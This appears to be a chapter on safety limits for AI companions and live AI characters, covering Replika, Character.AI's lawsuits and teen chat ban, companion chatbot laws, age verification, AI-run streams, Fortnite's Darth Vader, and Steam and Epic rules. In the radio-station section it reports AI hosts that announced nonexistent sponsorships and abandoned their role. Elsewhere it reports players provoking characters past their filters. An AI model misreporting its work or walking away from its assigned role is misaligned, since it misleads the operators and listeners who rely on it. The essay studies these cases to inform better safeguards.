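Replika, made by the American company Luka, gives each user a single lasting companion to name and shape. By early 2023, paying users could make the companion a romantic partner and take part in erotic role-play with it.

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the developer of the chatbot app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The app asked for a name, an email address and a gender, but it did not check users' ages or block those who said they were children. The regulator also objected that some replies were unsuitable for minors, and that a child cannot enter the kind of contract Luka would need to justify using the data. Luka had 20 days to respond and faced a possible fine of €20 million or 4% of its turnover.

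At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for everyone. The Italian order had not required this, since it concerned data and the protection of minors in Italy. Companions that had flirted with their users for months now changed the subject. Many users complained that their companions had lost the rest of their personality too, and some called them "lobotomised". Moderators of the main Reddit forum for Replika posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the January version, but didn't give newer users that option.

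De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who felt their companion was no longer the same individual were more likely to mourn the loss and to value the "new" companion less than the original. Further experiments supported this link. Users also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Users who volunteer for research on Replika may well be more attached than the average user, so the results are better evidence of how such a change can affect people than of how many it hurts.

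A wrongly blocked sentence in AI Dungeon interrupts a story, but Luka changed a companion its users thought they knew, after encouraging their attachment and charging for part of it. A limit set before launch avoids this harm. An operator that has to add one later can reduce the harm by giving notice and by testing whether the change affects anything beyond the content it is meant to remove. Applying the limit only to new accounts, as Luka eventually did, spares existing users, but this isn't an option when the people at risk are children who already have accounts.

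Italy's regulator fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and found that its age checks still had faults.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, lets users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation with a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued that October, alleging that the service lacked proper safeguards and that its design encouraged compulsive use. Other families also sued, including the parents of a 17-year-old in Texas, who alleged that a character had brought up self-harm unprompted and described it as feeling good.

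In May 2025 the judge in the Florida case let most of it proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle that suit and related ones (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The terms are secret, and the cases ended before a court decided whether the conversations had caused the deaths.

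The Kentucky Attorney General sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, alleging that they had marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. As of mid-October, no other attorney general had sued, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Pennsylvania's medical board took action in May over a character that presented itself as a licensed doctor. None of these allegations has been proved in court.

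Character.AI added safeguards in stages. On the day Setzer's mother filed suit, it introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In December 2024 it gave under-18s a separate model with filters on input and output, and added a notice after an hour of continuous use. Teenagers could still have open-ended conversations with the same character every day, indefinitely.

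On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. Fortune (2025) reports that the company saw itself as going further than its competitors. Minors could still read their old conversations but not continue them.

### From free chat to three choices

The replacement was a format called Stories. A player picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the software generate one. The AI tells the story and stops often for the player to make a decision (Engadget, *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*). In *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, a TechRadar reviewer describes playing a ready-made story about a vampire princess who works in a magical café while hiding from the Royal Guards. The story moved through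 fixed points, each with an illustration and three options, and the reviewer could not talk freely to the characters.

A story with ten choice points and three options at each has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ routes, and every move comes from a menu. In free chat, the player can type any sentence at each of those points.

Façade lets the player type freely but responds with recorded dialogue, whereas Stories mostly limits the player to set options and has a model guide the narrative. The player can't draw the princess into a sexual conversation or confide in her night after night, because no option allows it. That removes the user's part in the slow build-up, along with the emotional disclosures that pulled models furthest from their trained manner in the drift experiments. But the model can still produce an unsuitable passage, so the operator needs an output filter. A premise typed by the player can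 also introduce unsuitable material. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reports that the company has said Stories won't reuse sensitive material from old chats.

The menu can make users less safe as well as less free. A teenager who is thinking about suicide can't tell the princess, so the software can't detect this and suggest a helpline. Whether that is a loss depends on how well the characters responded before the menu, and judging by the lawsuits, they sometimes responded very badly.

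TechRadar's reviewer found the format restrictive and suggested something between free chat and a choice of three options. Systems that select authored scenes while letting players type, such as Dramamancer, are one candidate, but they would bring back the open text box and most of the problem it causes.

### What happened to the teenagers

There is little evidence of what young users did next. TechCrunch's *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* describes mixed reactions on Reddit, where some teenagers were disappointed but thought the company was right. A few comments can't show how many users accepted Stories, how many lied about their age, and how many moved to a service with fewer rules. The last two groups are especially important. If the most attached users were also the most likely to leave, Character.AI could have become safer without making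 those users safer.

The Tech Justice Law Project, a campaign group, warned that suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on a character could itself affect them psychologically. Replika raised the same problem with older users. The four weeks' notice and the two-hour limit may have made the loss easier, but nobody has shown that they did.

Character.AI's later bankruptcy doesn't settle the matter either. The company filed on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The effect of losing teenage chat can't be separated from the effects of the lawsuits and the high cost of running the service.

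### What companion chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier. Neither bans minors or caps the time anyone may spend:

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer users to crisis services. For known minors, measures against sexually explicit images and against urging the minor into sexual conduct | A protocol to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
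| Session length | For known minors, a reminder to take a break at least every three hours | None |
| Disclosure | A notice that the character is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | A notice at the start, repeated at least every three hours |
| Age | No age check, but a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | None |

California also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals.

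The three-hour reminder targets long sessions. If the clock restarts with each session, a teenager who talks to a character for 50 minutes every evening will spend 35 hours with it over six weeks without seeing a reminder. The crisis protocol starts when a user talks about self-harm, which may happen only after weeks of growing isolation.

California's stricter duties also depend on whether the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that never checks has fewer duties. Colorado's privacy law is tougher because a 2024 amendment imposes extra duties on platforms that know a user is under 18 or wilfully disregard it, according to *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a student report that examined Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI. Australian industry codes in force since March 2026 go further and require age checks on companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit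 material.

SB 243 exempts a bot in a video game if it can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Because the exemption depends on what the bot *can* discuss, a game studio will seldom qualify just by telling a language model to stay on topic.

### Checking age, and what it costs

An age limit doesn't require anyone to recognise harm as it builds up. If a 14-year-old can't have the conversation, a classifier doesn't need to detect harm in it. This is a strong argument for a limit where the possible harm is severe and the other defences are weak. It explains why child-safety advocates praised Character.AI's decision, even as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

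The limit works only if the operator can tell who is under 18. A Welsh government guide on Hwb notes that users can easily give a false date of birth when they enter it themselves. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-checking tools with outside ones. Its in-house tool analyses users' chats, according to Futurism's *Scratch That*. Chats can be misleading evidence of age on a role-play service, because users may play characters much older or younger than themselves.

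Even a good age check makes many mistakes at this scale. According to Kentucky's complaint, 21.6 million US accounts had been created by March 2025, of which 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. Suppose that 5% of the other 19.5 million belonged to minors, and that a tool caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It would flag about 880,000 minors and 930,000 adults, and miss nearly 100,000 minors. These percentages are invented, but they show why operators need to let users appeal. To do so, users usually have to give an identity document or a photo of their face to a company that may already hold their intimate conversations.

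That worry arose in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The first bid for its platform, from a company formed one day earlier, included users' chat histories and put no limits on what the buyer could do with them. Forty-two attorneys general objected. After the auction, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bidder would not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. Adults' chat histories will transfer if the court approves the sale at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. The promise to exclude minors' data depends on the company's age checks, and the states believe that it misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adults', which would then go to the buyer.

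The buyer could also drop the age limit. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) stresses that the restrictions on minors are voluntary. In their notice to the court, the states add that the restrictions don't cover Stories or minors whom the company fails to identify. They want any buyer to restrict open-ended chat for minors and to verify age by more than a declared birthday.

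A limit at 18 also treats a 17-year-old like a 13-year-old. Older teenagers study *Hamlet* at school and can borrow novels about abuse or suicide from a library, and many used Character.AI to write harmless adventures. The best defense of the limit is that a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to the reader and can adapt to that person's loneliness. This justifies limits on long, intimate conversation with a single character much better than limits on dark themes. Stories roughly follows that distinction, since it removes the conversation but keeps the fiction.

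OpenAI still lets teenagers chat with ChatGPT, but with more restrictions. In August 2026 it began trying to enrol young users automatically in a stricter mode, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. An adult wrongly flagged as a teenager gets a more cautious chatbot rather than losing access, so mistakes do less harm. But a correctly identified teenager can still return to the same conversation every night, and OpenAI still has to notice when it becomes harmful.

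## Live shows and game characters that speak in public

A bad reply in a private story reaches one player, who can undo it or ask for another. On a livestream or in a multiplayer game, other people hear it at once, and someone may post a recording before the operator notices. The operator also depends on a streaming platform or game store, which can suspend the show over a single sentence.

A famous character or a real performer can lose some of their reputation too. In September 2026 the streamer N3on announced a round-the-clock AI double with the words "don't make me do anything that can jail me", according to Ocho (2026), in *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*. (N3on then told viewers that it wasn't AI.)

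A show that never stops gives rare errors many chances to occur. If its characters speak one line every five seconds, they speak 17,280 lines a day. If one line in a million is bad enough to get the show suspended, such a line will come up about once every 58 days on average.

### *Nothing, Forever* and its fallback model

*Nothing, Forever* was an endless animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* on the streaming platform Twitch. A collective called Mismatch Media made the show and launched it on 14 December 2022. According to *AI-Generated Sitcom Nothing, Forever Booted from Twitch*, OpenAI's Davinci, a version of GPT-3, wrote the dialogue, Microsoft software voiced it, and a game engine animated the scenes. By February, tens of thousands of people were watching at once.

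On 6 February 2023, Twitch suspended the AI-generated Seinfeld parody for 14 days because its Seinfeld character, Larry Feinberg, had delivered a transphobic stand-up routine. The show had been streaming for 54 days. *Twitch suspends AI-generated Seinfeld parody over transphobic jokes* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023) gives an example of Larry's usual material: "What's a bear with no teeth? A gummy bear."

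Skyler Hartle of Mismatch Media first blamed a change of model. Davinci had an outage that left the show cycling through empty rooms, so the team switched to Curie, a less sophisticated OpenAI model. In a statement quoted by TheGamer, Hartle said that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but "were not successful with Curie", and that the team would not use Curie as a fallback again. ForkLog reported that Hartle and co-developer Brian Habersberger later said they had wrongly assumed that OpenAI's moderation system was checking the characters' lines.

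The later explanation is more plausible. A moderation tool that reads finished text should score a sentence the same whichever model wrote it, although a cruder model may write more sentences that the tool misjudges. If no check was working, the weeks without offensive lines showed only that Davinci seldom wrote them, and the team mistook those weeks for evidence that the safeguard worked. They could have found the gap by sending an offensive line through the system to see whether it reached the voice software.

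Dropping Curie would not have closed that gap, but Hartle and Habersberger also promised a moderation system and a backup. Near the end of the suspension, The Verge reported that the team still could not rule out a repeat. The show returned on 8 March, as Peters announced in *The AI Seinfeld show will begin streaming again Wednesday following suspension*.

A live AI show can survive a suspension. In January 2023, Twitch banned Neuro-sama, an AI character run by a developer known as Vedal, for two weeks. In a stream the previous month, the character had answered a question about the Holocaust with "I'm not sure if I believe it". Vedal was not sure exactly why Twitch imposed the ban, but had already worked on the filters and the character's responses because of that remark (Anime News Network, 2023). By January 2026, Neuro-sama had nearly a million followers and had overtaken the popular streamer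 Jynxzi in paid subscriptions (Tubefilter, 2026).

### ai_sponge and audience suggestions

ai_sponge, a parody of the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, started on Twitch on 5 March 2023. Viewers suggested topics through the chat service Discord, with no restrictions, and AI produced the characters' dialogue, voices and movements. The anonymous owner advertised the channel as PG-13 but had no control over what the characters said. They kept returning to sex, and also discussed drug misuse, depression and tax fraud.

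Twitch took the channel down within 48 hours for breaking its terms of service. The channel soon returned and also began streaming on YouTube, but further bans followed. Twitch now lists the original channel as unavailable, and YouTube has removed its version.

The channel grew between those bans. It went from about 1,300 Twitch followers in its first days to 26,000 by the end of the month, and its YouTube channel reached about 221,000 subscribers by June. Clips of the oddest conversations spread as memes, which gave viewers a reason to keep suggesting strange topics and the owner little commercial reason to stop them.

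The parody also carried a legal risk that a content filter would not have reduced. It used the characters' exact names, close copies of their voices, and 3D models from a 2003 SpongeBob game. Commentators doubted that parody would excuse so much copying.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, its online shooting game. Players could recruit Vader to their squad and talk to him aloud. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his answers, and other software converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had died in 2024. Jones had reportedly signed over the rights to an AI version of his voice, and Disney published a statement of support from his family.

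The *Fortnite* update that added an AI-powered Darth Vader went live at 7 am Eastern time. By 8:30 people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while asking what food he ate. Vader repeated the word in his rebuke, which PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) quotes as "'Freaking, fucking'—such vulgarity does not become you." Epic said it changed the system within 30 minutes of the incident, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*.

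In another clip, Vader appeared to say an anti-gay slur. Epic replied that Vader had been responding to a prompt about "carcinogens", and that it had fixed this as well. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes two milder remarks. When asked about Spanish, Vader called it useful for "smugglers and spice-traders". He also told a player to forget about a nearby officially licensed Jeep because the Force was a better ally. Few content filters would flag the Jeep remark, but the carmaker might object to it.

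Epic had already given the model instructions and filters. Someone who examined the game's code found prohibitions on subjects including romance, politics and negative body image. Epic also turned the feature off by default for children and made Vader leave the squad of any player who repeatedly tried to get around the limits. That player could not recruit him again during that session.

The performers' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the US labour board three days after the launch. The union said it supported the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas. It objected that Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions had replaced human performers, including those who used to imitate Vader's voice in games, without giving notice or bargaining over terms. According to Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, the dispute was about the process, not the technology. Approval from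 the Jones family and Disney did not settle the dispute, because neither could bargain for the living performers.

### Four radio stations without a producer

In May 2026 the San Francisco company Andon Labs reported on four internet radio stations that AI models had run for about six months. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each got $20, the same starting prompt, and control over the music, programming, finances and contact with listeners. Each had to develop a radio personality and make a profit.

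The same start produced very different hosts, and three of them ran into trouble:

- Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air, according to Barrett Media's *Andon Labs Experiment* (2026). The headline of O'Brien, in *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can’t be trusted alone*, is followed by the summary that it "tried to incite a revolution".
- Gemini narrated mass deaths in a cheerful tone and called listeners "biological processors", according to Gadget Review's *AI Radio Hosts Turn Into Unhinged Conspiracy Machines*.
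- Grok announced sponsorship deals that did not exist. Gemini won the only real one, worth $45.

Press reports tend to favour the strangest moments, and with one station per model, the experiment can't separate a model's habits from chance. It does show problems that a filter on single lines would probably miss, such as constantly playing protest songs that are harmless on their own, or sounding delighted in an otherwise accurate news item about a disaster.

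Andon Labs let AI models run radio stations without human guidance, and the stations were still on air when The Decoder published *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. A commercial broadcaster would want a producer to listen regularly and restart any host whose manner had changed.

### Checks, delays and an off switch

The safest place for a live show's content check is just before the voice software, because every line has to pass through that point, whichever model wrote it. If the check stops responding, the show should play recorded material rather than unchecked lines. Recorded material is also a better fallback than an untested model during an outage. A few more hours of empty rooms would have disrupted *Nothing, Forever* much less than a month off air.

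A broadcast delay gives time to check material before it airs. A show that takes no live suggestions can generate whole scenes several minutes ahead, so a filter can read each joke in context and a person can review the doubtful ones. But a show that runs all week needs someone on duty for 168 hours, which is more than four full-time jobs. A game character has to respond much faster. Few players would keep talking to Vader if he took 30 seconds to answer each question, so a game has to rely mostly on fast automatic checks.

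Audience input needs stricter limits than a private player's, because many people can try to provoke a character at once and share what works. If a million players each try once, and one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, about ten will get a clip worth posting. A show can avoid much of this by letting viewers vote among topics its staff have approved. Filtering viewers' own suggestions is weaker, since an innocent topic can still lead to a bad scene.

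Designers can also limit what a character talks about. A match commentator needs the score and the result, and players can't lead it into a discussion of the Holocaust if they have no way to speak to it. A character that does answer players can stay in role while declining a question. Vader, for instance, can dismiss almost any question as beneath him.

A report button helps operators find what their checks missed, but a player who has deliberately provoked Vader is more likely to post the result than report it, so staff also need to watch public clips. They need a way to turn off generation for everyone without waiting for players to install an update. When generation is off, the game should use recorded lines and give players another way to open any door that depended on the character's answer.

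### What Steam asks developers to declare

Since January 2024, Steam, the largest store for PC games, has separated material that AI produces before release from material it produces during play. Staff at Valve, which owns Steam, can inspect pre-generated art before players see it, but not dialogue generated during play. Valve's *Content Survey* therefore requires developers of games with live-generated content to describe "what kind of guardrails you're putting on your AI" to stop it from generating illegal content. Valve said at the start that much of each disclosure would appear on the game's store page, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024).

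In January 2026 Valve reworded Steam's AI disclosure form. Developers now answer yes or no to whether they use generative AI to make content for the game, "either pre-rendered or live-generated", and the question also covers the store page. Efficiency gains from AI-powered development tools are "not the focus of this section", according to a new passage quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. The form covers content that players consume, such as artwork, sound, narrative and translation. The live-generation option also mentions code, as The Nerd Stash notes, so it covers a game that generates some of its own rules during play.

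PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* notes that developers must still describe their guardrails. Players can report illegal live-generated content through Steam's in-game overlay.

The guardrail question covers only illegal content. Vader's swearing broke no law, so a developer could answer the question truthfully and still release a character who swears at children. Steam's other content rules also apply, but the survey includes no minimum standard for guardrails and no instruction on whether developers must report a change of model. Valve does, however, currently refuse to release games that generate adults-only sexual content during play, because it considers the legal and customer risks too great.

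### Epic's rules for other people's characters

A year after Vader, Epic gave a similar tool to the independent developers who build games, called islands, inside *Fortnite*. A developer writes a short description of a character and chooses a voice, and the character can then talk with players and trigger events in the game. Epic released the tool for testing in April 2026 and from 30 July let developers publish islands that use it.

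Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) introduces rule 1.22 for these characters. Developers must not create one that gives medical or mental health guidance, or one that acts as a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion. They also must not try to get around Epic's safety systems. Penalties go up to an account ban.

| | Steam | *Fortnite* islands |
|---|---|---|
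| Who provides the safeguards | The developer, who describes them to Valve | Epic, whose filters developers must not bypass |
| Specific prohibitions | Adults-only sexual content generated during play | Medical or mental health guidance, intimate companions |
| How players report a problem | In-game overlay | A "Conversational AI" option in the report menu |

Because Epic bans companions outright, it doesn't have to detect the slow harm that role-play services struggle with. The ban also excludes harmless work, such as a comedy about a terrible first date. Epic can be this strict because most *Fortnite* islands don't need such a character, whereas Steam sells whole games about romance.

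According to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, reporting a conversation sends Epic a text log of it, which Epic uses to improve its safeguards. Epic doesn't otherwise store transcripts. This protects players' privacy, but Epic can't go back and count the failures nobody reported. As with Vader, children need a parent's permission to talk to these characters.

Epic has also changed how it obtains voices. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) reports that, for 36 of its own characters, the company recorded independent actors who agreed to let it build voice models from their performances. Epic says it will next work with the relevant guilds and with actors who previously voiced *Fortnite* characters. Developers cannot edit the voices or personas of some of these characters, including Peely.

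Developers have less control over the model. Epic used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in April, but its current documentation describes models that Epic hosts itself. Epic's filters apply either way, but a character that behaved well in the spring tests may behave differently on a new model, so its developer should test it again.
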